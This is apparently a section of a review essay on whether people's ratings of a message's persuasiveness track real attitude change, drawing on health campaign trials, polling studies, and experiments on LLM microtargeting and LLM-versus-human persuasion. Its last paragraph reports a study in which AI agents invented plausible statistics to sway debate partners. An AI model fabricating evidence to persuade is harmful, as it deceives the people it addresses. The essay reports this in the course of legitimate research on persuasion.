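Another defence of ratings is that a good impression of a message leads to a change of mind, rather than the other way round. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, analysed five data sets of 119 to 237 people each. Two concerned messages meant to frighten people, and the other three used 15 public service announcements between them. Their main analyses used structural equation models, which test how well an assumed set of causal relationships reproduces the correlations in the data. In all five data sets, models in which ratings influenced persuasion fit better than models in which persuasion influenced ratings.

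If impressions do cause persuasion, individual-level correlations become more relevant to choosing messages. But data collected at one moment are weak evidence about causal order, and a model that compares two directions can miss something that influences both impressions and persuasion, such as existing sympathy for the message's position. A newer study, *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs* (Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues, 2022), used five waves of data on young people and a tobacco campaign, and found effects in both directions. Favourable ratings led to more of the beliefs that the campaign wanted to spread, and holding those beliefs led to more favourable ratings. A rating therefore partly reflects what the person already believed, whether because of earlier messages or anything else.

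### A trial that tested people

The dispute matters because researchers studying AI and persuasion still draw conclusions from ratings. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues used a language model to match political advertisements to people's personalities. Across three studies with a total of 1,767 people, participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive than unmatched ones, and a pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference.

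Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the objection that individual-level correlations do not justify conclusions about messages. One of their two answers is that their scale included items on attitudes and intentions, such as "Overall, I like this ad", and that these reliably indicate which messages persuade. But the evidence for that concerns attitudes towards whatever a message recommends, and a person can like an advertisement and still vote against the party that paid for it. People also tend to like advertisements for things they already favour, a concern that applies to any other rating too.

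They also cite a randomised trial by Ma and co-workers as evidence against the critics. Ma's team recruited 1,514 American adolescents who were open to vaping and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched three advertisements about the health harms of vaping from the US government's campaign The Real Cost. Another watched three advertisements about addiction from the same campaign, and a control group watched three neutral videos about vaping products. Participants watched their videos at each of three weekly visits and answered a final survey a week later. The outcome was susceptibility to vaping, scored from 1 to 4 as the average of answers to three questions, such as whether the person might vape in the next year.

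The team measured both kinds of rating described in the last section. For effect perceptions, viewers answered three questions, such as how much the advertisement discouraged them from vaping. For message perceptions, they responded to six statements, including that the advertisement was informative and that it grabbed their attention. The team then looked for a link between ratings and outcomes in three ways.

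They first compared the campaign's advertisements with the control videos. The advertisements scored 0.89 standard deviations higher on effect perceptions and 0.34 higher on message perceptions, and they lowered susceptibility at the final survey by 0.17. The videos with higher ratings were therefore also more effective, as Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020) had found when they compared advertisements from the campaign with control videos in *Evaluating the actual and perceived effectiveness of e-cigarette prevention advertisements among adolescents*. This is an easy test, because viewers can readily tell that an advertisement about lung damage discourages vaping more than a narrated text about how manufacturers make the devices, and campaign planners don't need ratings to choose between the two.

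Adolescents who gave higher ratings on the first visit were less susceptible to vaping over the following weeks. The link was stronger for effect perceptions (a standardised coefficient of −.38) than for message perceptions (−.17). The analysis controlled for trial group, so it compared adolescents who had watched the same set of advertisements. O'Keefe said that individual-level results like this one cannot be used to rank messages.

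Carrella and colleagues emphasise a result from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. By this analysis, effect perceptions carried all of the advertisements' effect on susceptibility, and message perceptions carried 17% of it. The calculation multiplies the advertisements' effect on ratings by the link between ratings and susceptibility. Random assignment makes the first number trustworthy, but the second again comes from comparing people who gave higher ratings with people who gave lower ones. The researchers did not measure susceptibility on this scale before the first videos, so they could not adjust for adolescents who were already less drawn to vaping and therefore found the advertisements more discouraging. If the advertisements have a large effect on ratings, and ratings are strongly linked to susceptibility, the product will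 be large even if ratings have no effect on susceptibility.

The trial contains one comparison between real messages. The advertisements about health harms got higher ratings than those about addiction, by 0.21 standard deviations on effect perceptions and 0.14 on message perceptions. They also left adolescents less susceptible by 0.05 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .445). The higher-rated set may have been the more effective one, but with only two sets, a random guess would be right half the time.

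Ma and co-workers said that they could not test the ratings of individual messages, and they recommended studies that could. Their trial supports asking viewers about an advertisement's effect on them rather than its quality, at least for predicting which people will be less open to vaping. It does not fully answer O'Keefe, because nearly all of its evidence concerns differences between people or between the advertisements and neutral videos. Ratings did worse in another comparison between real messages, Chang and colleagues' test of sombre and humorous texts, where they did not reflect the advantage of the sombre ones.

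### How much noise could hide

The comparison between the two sets of vaping advertisements also suggests a better defence of ratings than any of the replies. Ratings could be excellent at ranking messages and still appear to fail, because the experiments used to test them are too small to rank the messages correctly. The advertisements differed from the control videos by 0.89 standard deviations in effect perceptions and by 0.17 in susceptibility. At the same ratio, the rating gap of 0.21 between the two sets of advertisements would predict a susceptibility gap of 0.04, close to the 0.05 the team observed. Detecting a gap of 0.04 reliably takes about 9,800 people per group, and the trial had about 500.

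The noise ceiling puts a number on this. Suppose that the true effects of a set of messages vary with standard deviation σ, and that an experiment measures each effect with standard error s. The measured effects then have a variance of σ² + s², because the random errors add to the real differences. Now imagine a perfect predictor that gives the true effect of every message. It shares only the real variation, σ², with the measured effects, so its correlation with them is

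ceiling = σ² / (σ × √(σ² + s²)) = σ / √(σ² + s²)

If σ is 1 and s is 1.5, the ceiling on a measure's average correlation is 1/√3.25, or about .55. In such a study, even a perfect measure would appear to rank 31% of message pairs in the wrong order.

These are realistic numbers. A standard deviation of 1 percentage point lies within the range for American campaign advertisements, and a standard error of 1.5 is what 400 people per message would give on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. The ceiling rises slowly as studies grow:

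| People per message | Standard error (points) | Highest possible correlation | Pairs a perfect predictor would appear to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | .32 | 60% |
| 400 | 1.5 | .55 | 69% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | .80 | 80% |
| 3,800 | 0.49 | .90 | 86% |

If the studies in O'Keefe's review had been like the top row, an accuracy of 58% would be nearly the highest possible. If they had been like the second row, the observed correlation of .25 would correspond to a correlation of about .45 with the messages' true effects. Errors in the ratings would lower the figures further, so Kim and Cappella (2019), in *An efficient message evaluation protocol*, recommend collecting enough ratings of each message from people in the target audience.

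The ceiling is much higher when messages differ more. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a typical difference equivalent to about 6 points on this scale, and the earlier reviews they cite found a somewhat larger one. Differences of that size imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between messages. With only 100 people per message, the ceiling would then be .86, and a perfect predictor would appear to be right in 83% of pairs, so 58% is poor by comparison. Noise could therefore explain much of the ratings' weak performance when researchers compare polished versions of the same campaign, but much less of it when the messages take quite different approaches. Adjusting for noise also makes little difference to the average correlation of −.053, which would stay near zero.

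Noise can also make ratings look more predictive than they are. In many studies, the same people rate a message and report their attitudes or intentions. Suppose several messages are equally persuasive and equally well liked, and a different group reads each one. By chance, some groups will contain more people who were already inclined to agree, and those groups will both rate their message higher and report more favourable attitudes. The group averages will therefore correlate about as strongly as ratings and attitudes do across individuals. If that correlation is .33, the higher-rated message will appear more persuasive in 61% of pairs, even though all the messages are equally persuasive. That is more than the 58% in O'Keefe's review. Real differences in how much people like the messages would weaken this effect, but removing it requires collecting ratings and outcomes from separate groups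 of people, as O'Keefe has suggested.

A convincing test would need many messages, since each one contributes a single point to the correlation. Suppose the true message-level correlation is .5 and the experiment measures each message's effect with 400 people. The noise ceiling lowers the expected observed correlation to .28, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 100 messages, or 40,000 people, plus a separate group of raters. Few academic teams can afford this, although the campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had more than ten times as many participants.

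## Why can a message be rated persuasive and still change no one's mind?

Noise in small experiments can make good ratings look useless. But a well-rated message may also persuade nobody, in large part because of how people arrive at their ratings. Some influences raise the scores of every message on a topic, which does little harm when the aim is to choose between messages. Others give the less persuasive message a higher score.

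### People like messages they already agree with

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may correlate with later quitting because smokers who are already close to quitting find anti-smoking advertisements more convincing. If so, a high rating is better evidence that the rater was ready to change than that the message can change people.

O'Keefe lists more than 20 studies in which people's ratings of a message correlated with what they already thought or did. Smokers tended to rate anti-smoking messages higher if they smoked less, had tried to quit or already planned to, and in several studies non-smokers rated the messages higher than smokers did. People who firmly avoided marijuana rated anti-marijuana advertisements more favourably than users did, while people at high risk of using drugs gave low ratings to all kinds of anti-drug messages. People who already favoured condoms gave higher ratings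 to Instagram posts about using them, and consistent condom users rated safer-sex announcements as more effective than less consistent users did.

In the most telling study on the list, frequent drinkers rated beer advertisements as more effective than less frequent drinkers did. People seem to give higher ratings to messages that take their side. If healthier people were simply more generous raters, frequent drinkers should have given the advertisements lower scores.

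The listed studies link high ratings more clearly to agreement with a message than to readiness to change. Non-smokers have nothing to quit, and people who have had the HPV vaccine can't be persuaded to get it, yet both groups rate the relevant messages highly. Two of the studies did measure readiness, and people who were closer to changing gave higher ratings, but O'Keefe offers readiness only as a hypothesis. People who already agree have no change left to make, but people who are ready to change will probably do so with or without the message.

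Readers' agreement with a message's position can distort a ranking, mainly when the messages take different positions or reach different audiences. If a mostly left-wing panel rates an AI's argument for stricter gun laws above a human's argument against them, the panel's politics could explain the whole difference. If researchers instead randomly assign similar readers to two messages that argue for the same position, agreement should raise both scores by about the same amount, though one text may still please supporters more than the other does.

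### Supporters have little room to move

A message can be rated higher than others just by pleasing people who already agree with it. In a hypothetical audience of 70 supporters and 30 opponents of a policy, people rate each message from 1 to 7 and their own support for the policy from 0 to 100. Supporters start close to 100.

| | Rating by supporters | Rating by opponents | Average rating | Change in supporters | Change in opponents | Average change |
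|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 3 | 5.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Message B | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 1 | 8 | 3.1 |

Suppose 70% of raters already support a position and 30% do not. Message A's average rating is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1, which is higher than message B's 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7. But A raises average support by only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 points, while B raises it by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 points. Message A might be a rousing speech aimed at people who already agree. Supporters enjoy it and supply most of the ratings, but if a person's support is already 98 out of 100, it can rise by only 2 points.

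If a share s of the audience are supporters, A's average rating is 3 + 3s and B's is 4 + s, so A is rated higher whenever supporters are in the majority. But B produces more attitude change as long as the audience includes any opponents. Opponents' ratings alone would have correctly predicted which message changes attitudes more.

Researchers who measure attitude change can choose topics that avoid this problem. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared messages by 24 language models on ten issues. The average Democrat and the average Republican both held fairly moderate views on these issues, so both groups had room to become more supportive or more opposed.

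Real opponents rarely move eight times as far as supporters. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) argues from randomised experiments that people of all political leanings move in the direction of a message by about the same amount, typically around 5 percentage points. One experiment tested a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, proposed a flat income tax. In the control group, Democrats and Republicans were more than a point apart on a seven-point scale. The article raised support in both parties by between half a point and a full point. This is good evidence against a large difference in how far the two parties moved on that issue, but both evidently had room to rise. Lack of room matters more for outcomes such as votes, because a message can't gain a candidate the vote of someone who already intends to vote for them.

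People whose attitudes have room to change also don't necessarily change them. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) gave news articles about climate change to Americans who were sceptical about it. An overall index of attitudes rose by 0.11 standard deviations among weak sceptics but did not change among strong sceptics, who had more room to move. A campaign that follows the advice to listen to opponents might therefore do best to listen to mild ones, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution.

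### Judging the writing, or guessing about other people

Raters can tell whether a message is well written even if they have no idea whether it would change anyone's mind, so they may reward good writing that makes no difference to what people do. The COVID-19 study by Pink and colleagues is a possible example. Raters scored several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message, and the four best-rated ones all made people more willing to follow public health advice than seeing no message did. But none of them consistently beat a standard public health notice. A message that appealed to reciprocity did better than the notice in one experiment, but not in a nearly identical one about two weeks later.

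Raters may have noticed differences in wording that didn't affect what readers intended to do. But the experiments were too small to rule out a modest advantage for the best-rated messages, so they are weak evidence that the raters were wrong. They do show that a message can be rated higher than other messages without being clearly better than a dull official notice.

Other ratings are guesses about how a message would affect someone else. People tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. *Understanding the third-person perception* pooled 372 estimates from 106 studies and found that the effect depended on whether the influence seemed desirable and on who the other people were, including how vulnerable they seemed and how similar to the rater. It did not depend on how researchers carried out the studies.

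Some researchers have also proposed a first-person effect, in which people say they are more influenced than others by messages that are admirable to follow, such as public service announcements. The evidence for it is less settled. In *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) re-examined two meta-analyses that had failed to find it.

The gap between a message's expected effect on oneself and on others can reverse the ranking of two messages because it varies from message to message. Suppose raters expect a frightening leaflet about crime to move them by 1 point and others by 4, and a plain leaflet to move them by 2 points and others by 3. They will choose the plain leaflet if asked about themselves and the frightening one if asked about others. Research on the third-person effect can't show which choice is right, because it compares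 two sets of estimates and doesn't measure actual influence.

Before their experiment with sceptics, Tohidi and colleagues asked 795 people to predict how 60 climate articles would affect different kinds of reader. Forecasters of every political stance expected the largest shift among readers already committed to climate action, a smaller one among moderates, and either no shift or a backlash among sceptics. Committed readers have the least room to move, so the forecasters may have been predicting who would like the articles rather than whose views would change. But the researchers tested the articles only on sceptics, so the forecasts for committed readers could have been right.

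### People misreport their own change of mind

Pollsters often ask people directly whether a message changed their own minds, but this may be no better than asking whether the message is persuasive. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, pollsters asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and about 29% said "more likely".

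Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. They call this response substitution, where people answer a question about how their attitude has changed by stating what their attitude is. They found nearly 200 questions of this kind in American polls from 2017 and 2018.

Let Y(1) be a person's attitude after learning something and Y(0) the attitude the same person would have had without learning it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, because each person either learned the information or didn't. People answering a question in the *change format* ("Does this make you more or less likely to support him?") are supposed to report the sign of the difference. To do that, they have to work out their present attitude, imagine the other one and compare them.

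Graham and Coppock propose a *counterfactual format* that asks two questions. People first state their present attitude on an ordinary scale, then say how they would have answered if they had not known the information. The researcher subtracts one answer from the other. One example asks people how confident they are in the vaccines, then how they would have answered before the announcement of a pause in vaccination.

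Randomised experiments compared the two formats to find out which works better. In one test, people read a profile of Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. One version included a Democratic colleague's accusation of sexual harassment, which Cornish denied, and the other left it out. The experiment then compared support for Cornish between the two groups of readers.

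| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format | 87% less likely to support him, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 19% more likely, 57% no change |
| Counterfactual format (seven-point scale) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomised experiment (seven-point scale) | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers in the change format suggested that the accusation reduced support for Cornish mainly among Democrats. In the experiment, his support fell heavily among Republicans, with no detectable drop among Democrats, most of whom were probably never going to support him. Answers in the counterfactual format correctly placed the larger loss among Republicans but underestimated it by about half.

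Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, about as often as a coin toss would, while the counterfactual format got it wrong in 3. The change format is probably slightly better than this suggests, because several of the true effects were close to zero, where the direction an experiment finds is partly luck. The counterfactual format also had a small advantage, because some of the same answers were used in both its estimates and the experimental ones.

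*Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects the description of the counterfactual format's three errors. In two of them, neither the format nor the experiment produced an estimate distinguishable from zero. In the third, which concerned Democrats' views of Cornish, the format showed a clear loss and the experiment did not. The format's estimates also differed significantly from the experiment's in 6 of the 20 comparisons. The counterfactual format is a better question, but it can't replace a control group, and Graham and Coppock treat it as a measure of what people believe about their own change.

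The evidence for response substitution comes from changing the order of the questions. When people could first state their level of support, the share who reported any change was 10 percentage points lower. The drop was especially large for a list of provisions in President Trump's 2017 tax law. Asked directly, 70% of Republicans said the list had made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who could first say how much they supported the law. These groups were small, with 37 and 47 Republicans. The experiment found little effect of the list in either party, which suggests that even 30% was too high.

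These results are a reason for caution about rating scales worded to measure a message's effects. A smoker who already hates smoking can strongly agree that "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" just to express that dislike, so strong agreement does not establish that the message discouraged anyone. Graham and Coppock studied political information, and the bias may be smaller in health research. It may also raise the scores of all anti-smoking messages equally, in which case the scale could still rank them.

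### Professionals are poor forecasters too

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experienced campaigners are better than amateur raters at predicting which messages persuade. It used 172 messages on 21 American political issues. The messages were a couple of sentences long and came from real campaign material, such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One argued for legalising marijuana by citing a poll in which 66% of Americans supported it. Another, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalisation would increase crime.

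Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes how researchers first measured the messages' effects. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked everyone for their opinions. This produced 67,215 observations, each of which was one person's answer on one issue. In a separate survey, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions about the messages' effects, or about 15 each, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442, or about three each.

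Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65% of the practitioners had spent more than ten years in politics and 91% had helped to develop messages. Only 11% were Republicans, while 72% were Democrats, so the study is less informative about Republican campaigners.

Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than laypeople's. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on the issue. Practitioners' experience, sources of information and demographics explained little about who was accurate. Practitioners also disagreed with one another, according to an interview with Broockman summarised in Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, so they were not all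 applying the same mistaken rule.

The experiment had only about 390 observations per message, including people who read no message, so noise may make the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. But a large advantage of practitioners over laypeople would have shown up despite the noise, so the finding that experience hardly helped is more secure than the finding that nobody could predict much.

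Experience may not help, partly because there are few dependable lessons to learn. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the effects of choices in writing a message varied widely from case to case, even after accounting for the conditions that were supposed to explain the variation. A practitioner who sees one emotional appeal succeed therefore learns little about whether the next one will. Campaigns that don't run experiments also get almost no feedback on individual messages, because an election result reflects everything that happened in the race.

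Other studies have found more skill at forecasting persuasion. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' willingness to wear masks. The predictions correlated with the actual effects, and both professional groups were more accurate than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that practitioners were better at predicting which attempts to change behaviour would work best, while academics were better at predicting which would work worst. For short political messages, though, the study by Broockman and colleagues deserves more weight than the mask study because it covered 172 messages on many issues, rather than seven on one.

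Practitioners predicted effects on the public, much as raters in *I understand your perspective* chose the reply more likely to change a poster's view. The results are strong evidence against relying on such predictions. They have less bearing on scales that ask smokers or drinkers about their own reactions, which have different problems.

### Messages that work better than people think

Ratings can also be too low, because someone can dislike an argument and the person making it and still be persuaded by part of it. Coppock gives the example of a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving dinner for tougher border control. The progressive comes away furious with the uncle and slightly more opposed to a border wall, but a little more willing to spend money on other border security.

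The climate experiment by Tohidi and colleagues provides evidence that people underestimate some messages. Moderates and advocates of climate action expected the 60 articles to have little or no effect on sceptics, and sceptics expected them to backfire. The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics and randomly assigned two-thirds to read one of the articles and the rest to read about an unrelated topic, such as space exploration. The climate articles raised belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations, so all three groups had been too pessimistic about beliefs. Their low expectations were closer to the results for average support for climate policies, intentions to act and donations, on which the articles had no detectable effect.

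The forecasters also failed to predict which articles would work best, but this is a weak test because only about ten people read each article. The experiment is good evidence that people can wrongly dismiss a set of messages as useless. But the forecasters were judging other people's reactions, so the results don't show that the sceptics who changed their beliefs had a low opinion of what they read.

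Readers' ratings can also fail to reflect a difference in persuasion, as they did with Chang and colleagues' sombre and humorous texts. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility*, people received cues from doctors about whether medical claims were true. The type of cue affected how far people changed their opinions but had no significant effect on how persuasive they rated it. The estimated difference in ratings was 0.045 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.18. The ratings may have reflected a small part of the difference in opinion change, and the result doesn't show that people rated the more effective cue worse.

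The best evidence here for influence people don't notice comes from the Republicans who read about Cornish. Most of them said the accusation made no difference to their support, and almost as many said "more likely" as "less likely". Yet the accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Another possible explanation is that some Republicans knew they liked Cornish less but said "no change" out of loyalty to their party. The accusation was also damaging news, which could affect people quite differently from a well-written argument.

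## What happens when LLM persuasion is judged by both ratings and attitude change?

Most of the evidence on ratings so far concerns messages that people wrote. For messages written by LLMs, researchers have used both ratings and attitude change to study whether tailoring a message to its reader helps and whether LLMs persuade better than people do. Tailoring and LLMs both tend to look more effective when judged by ratings than by attitude change, but part of this gap arises because the studies compared different things.

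### Tailoring a message to its reader

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to suit the individual who will see it. LLMs make this easy, because a program can feed a reader's details into a model and get a new text within seconds.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, judged persuasion by ratings. They focused on openness to experience, a personality trait marked by seeking out new experiences rather than preferring the familiar. A language model scored real British political advertisements from Facebook on how much the text should appeal to open people. Participants rated ten advertisements each on a five-point scale and filled in a personality questionnaire. Ratings fell by 0.07 points in a sample of 440 people, and by 0.08 points in a sample of 804, for each standard deviation between a person's openness and the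 advertisement's score.

They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. The effect shrank to 0.01 points for GPT-3's versions (not statistically significant, p = .057) and 0.03 points for ChatGPT's. So even by ratings, the LLMs' tailoring helped very little. Someone two standard deviations away from a ChatGPT advertisement would rate it about 0.06 points lower than someone it suited perfectly.

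Simchon and colleagues nevertheless estimate that matching advertisements to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, and they note that far smaller margins decide elections. They simulated ratings and counted people as persuaded if their rating passed 3, the scale's midpoint. A person whose rating rises from 2.9 to 3.1 would count, even if they had always planned to vote for the party or never would. They defend ratings by citing the individual-level correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes, but this can't show that better-rated advertisements win more votes.

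Carrella and colleagues, who tested warnings about microtargeting, found a larger advantage. Matched advertisements averaged 2.68, 2.74 and 2.84 in their three studies, compared with 2.47, 2.59 and 2.65 for mismatched ones. The advantage was larger possibly in part because they recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, which made the mismatches large. They also used real Facebook advertisements, so their result shows the effect of selecting existing text rather than generating it with an LLM.

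Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured attitudes instead. They randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to four groups. One group saw no message, and another read a generic message written without any information about the reader. The largest group read messages tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age, occupation, religion and party. The last group read messages tailored to characteristics they did not have. GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, wrote the messages while participants waited. Each message argued for one of four political positions in about 200 words. Everyone answered five questions about their support for the position.

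The table gives each kind of message's persuasive effect in percentage points, compared with seeing no message:

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

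Tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .226). Giving GPT-4 more characteristics to tailor to made no detectable difference either. On renewable energy, no message had much effect, perhaps because support was already very high.

This result does not rule out a small benefit. A difference of −1.37 points with a p-value of .226 implies a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% interval from roughly −3.6 to 0.8, which includes a gain of half a point. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a gain of about that size from three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom conversed with one of 19 LLMs. Tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. None of the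 three ways of tailoring tested added more than 1 point.

Two smaller attitude studies are consistent with little or no benefit from tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 Americans gave their views on ten issues before and after reading about each. GPT-4's texts, tailored to each reader's demographics, politics and personal values, moved attitudes no more than neutral texts did. But no group read untailored texts by GPT-4, so the result could be due to bad tailoring or bad arguments.

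The main counterexample is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents, and clearly more persuasive when it had a little personal information about the other debater. This is evidence that attitude measures can detect a large benefit from tailoring. But each comparison involved only about 300 people, and the experiment's best-known figure, an increase of about 81% in the odds of persuasion, comes from comparing a tailored LLM with a human, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an LLM. The British experiments deserve more weight because they were far larger and compared LLMs with and without tailoring.

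### How much of the difference is due to the measure?

Tailored messages are rated as more persuasive, but measures of attitude change mostly show a small benefit from tailoring or none. Ratings may exaggerate the benefit, but the studies also differ in at least two other ways.

One difference between the studies is what they compared tailored messages with. Simchon and colleagues and Carrella and colleagues compared advertisements that suited the reader with advertisements that suited someone else, while Hackenburg and Margetts mainly compared tailored messages with generic ones. On the same measure of attitudes, Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages did 1.7 points better on average than wrongly tailored ones and 1.4 points worse than generic ones. Neither average difference was statistically significant, but both differences were significant for messages about NATO. On that issue,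 tailoring would therefore seem to help if tested only against mismatched messages and to hurt if tested only against generic ones. The generic comparison is the useful one for a campaign, which has no reason to send people messages meant for somebody else.

The studies also differed in what the messages were tailored to. The rating studies used personality, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political characteristics. Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics", and that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) pointed to decades of research showing that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes. Campaigns can also get these details, but they rarely know a voter's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, however, that their experiment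 had not shown AI tailoring to be useless, and that richer data might make it work.

Later attitude studies used richer data about participants and still found little benefit from tailoring. One method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested gave the LLM each participant's starting position and their explanation of it, which is arguably more useful for an argument about tax than a personality score. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave a chatbot people's demographics, a one-sentence self-portrait, and scores for openness to change and need for closure. Opinions moved by 0.93 points on a five-point scale after a debate with this chatbot, 0.87 after a debate with an untailored one, and 0.75 after reading a fixed statement. None of the differences from the fixed statement was statistically significant. But with just over 80 people per group, the experiment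 could have missed a benefit several times larger than the one in the British experiments.

No study here compares personality-tailored political messages with generic ones and measures attitudes in a large sample, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measure. The choice of comparison message probably explains a good part of it, since changing that message reversed the result within a single experiment.

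### LLMs against human authors

In a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues, people rated GPT-3's COVID-19 vaccination messages above official ones, an early example of an LLM beating human authors on ratings. Official text may be easier to beat on ratings than at changing behaviour. In Pink and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the best-rated messages didn't consistently change intentions more than a plain public health notice did.

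Studies that measured attitudes have mostly found LLMs and humans about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for experiments published up to May 2025 that compared the two directly. They found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. They reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the average outcomes for LLM and human messages, divided by the standard deviation and slightly adjusted for small samples. Positive values favour the LLM.

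The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point attitude scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30, that is an LLM advantage of 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8. About 76% of the spread among the estimates reflected differences between studies rather than chance, so the result supports rough equality on average but not in every setting.

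Where an experiment had several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. They preferred intentions and compliance to ratings, and used ratings only if a study offered nothing better. This was the case only for Karinshak and colleagues' study, which supplied two of the 12 estimates, from samples of 802 and 443 people. The other ten rest on attitudes, intentions or what people did. Readers could easily miss that two estimates rest on ratings, because the table of studies lists the vaccination ratings under the outcome type "attitude".

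Hölbling and colleagues checked whether the results varied with the LLM, the subject and the format (a single message or a conversation), but not with the outcome measure. Their published coefficients still allow a rough comparison. They fitted a model that predicts g from the LLM, subject and format together. Adding up its coefficients for the four studies of single messages gives these values:

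| Subject of the messages | LLM | Outcome | Predicted g |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination (Karinshak) | GPT-3 | Ratings | 0.17 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Policy support, intentions | −0.05 |
| Political policies | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Policy support | −0.05 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Agreement with the thesis | −0.10 |

The LLM was more persuasive than the human comparison only in the study that used ratings. This would be expected if ratings overstate the persuasiveness of LLM text, but it is only one study, and it also differs from the others in using official messages as the human comparison. The numbers are also approximate, because the paper lists seven single-message estimates in one place and eight in another.

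Mixing outcomes may also explain a strange result in the same statistical model, where GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appear more persuasive than GPT-4 once subject and format are held constant. The vaccination and health-story studies are the only pair in which an older and a newer model wrote in the same format on the same subject. The older models' apparent advantage therefore depends on comparing ratings in the vaccination study with support and intentions in the health-story study, and could be due entirely to the difference in measures.

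The overall conclusion doesn't depend on the ratings. If all 12 estimates had equal weight, removing the two from the vaccination study would lower the average from 0.02 to about −0.01. The meta-analysis is good evidence that these LLMs were roughly as persuasive as the people they were compared with. It can't show how much ratings distort such comparisons, partly because the selection rule kept most ratings out. The meta-analysis also excluded studies in which the same people judged both the LLM's text and the human's, a common design for ratings.

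Noels and colleagues describe further comparisons that the meta-analysis doesn't include. In one, GPT-4 persuaded people about as well as professional political consultants did, and was often ahead on right-leaning issues. In another, Timm and co-workers told AI agents to invent plausible statistics and use them in debates tailored to the participant. These agents shifted people's positions significantly more than ordinary human arguments did. This is a reason for concern about what such a system can do, but it isn't a fair comparison of AI and human authors, because the invented statistics, the tailoring and the debate format could each have contributed.

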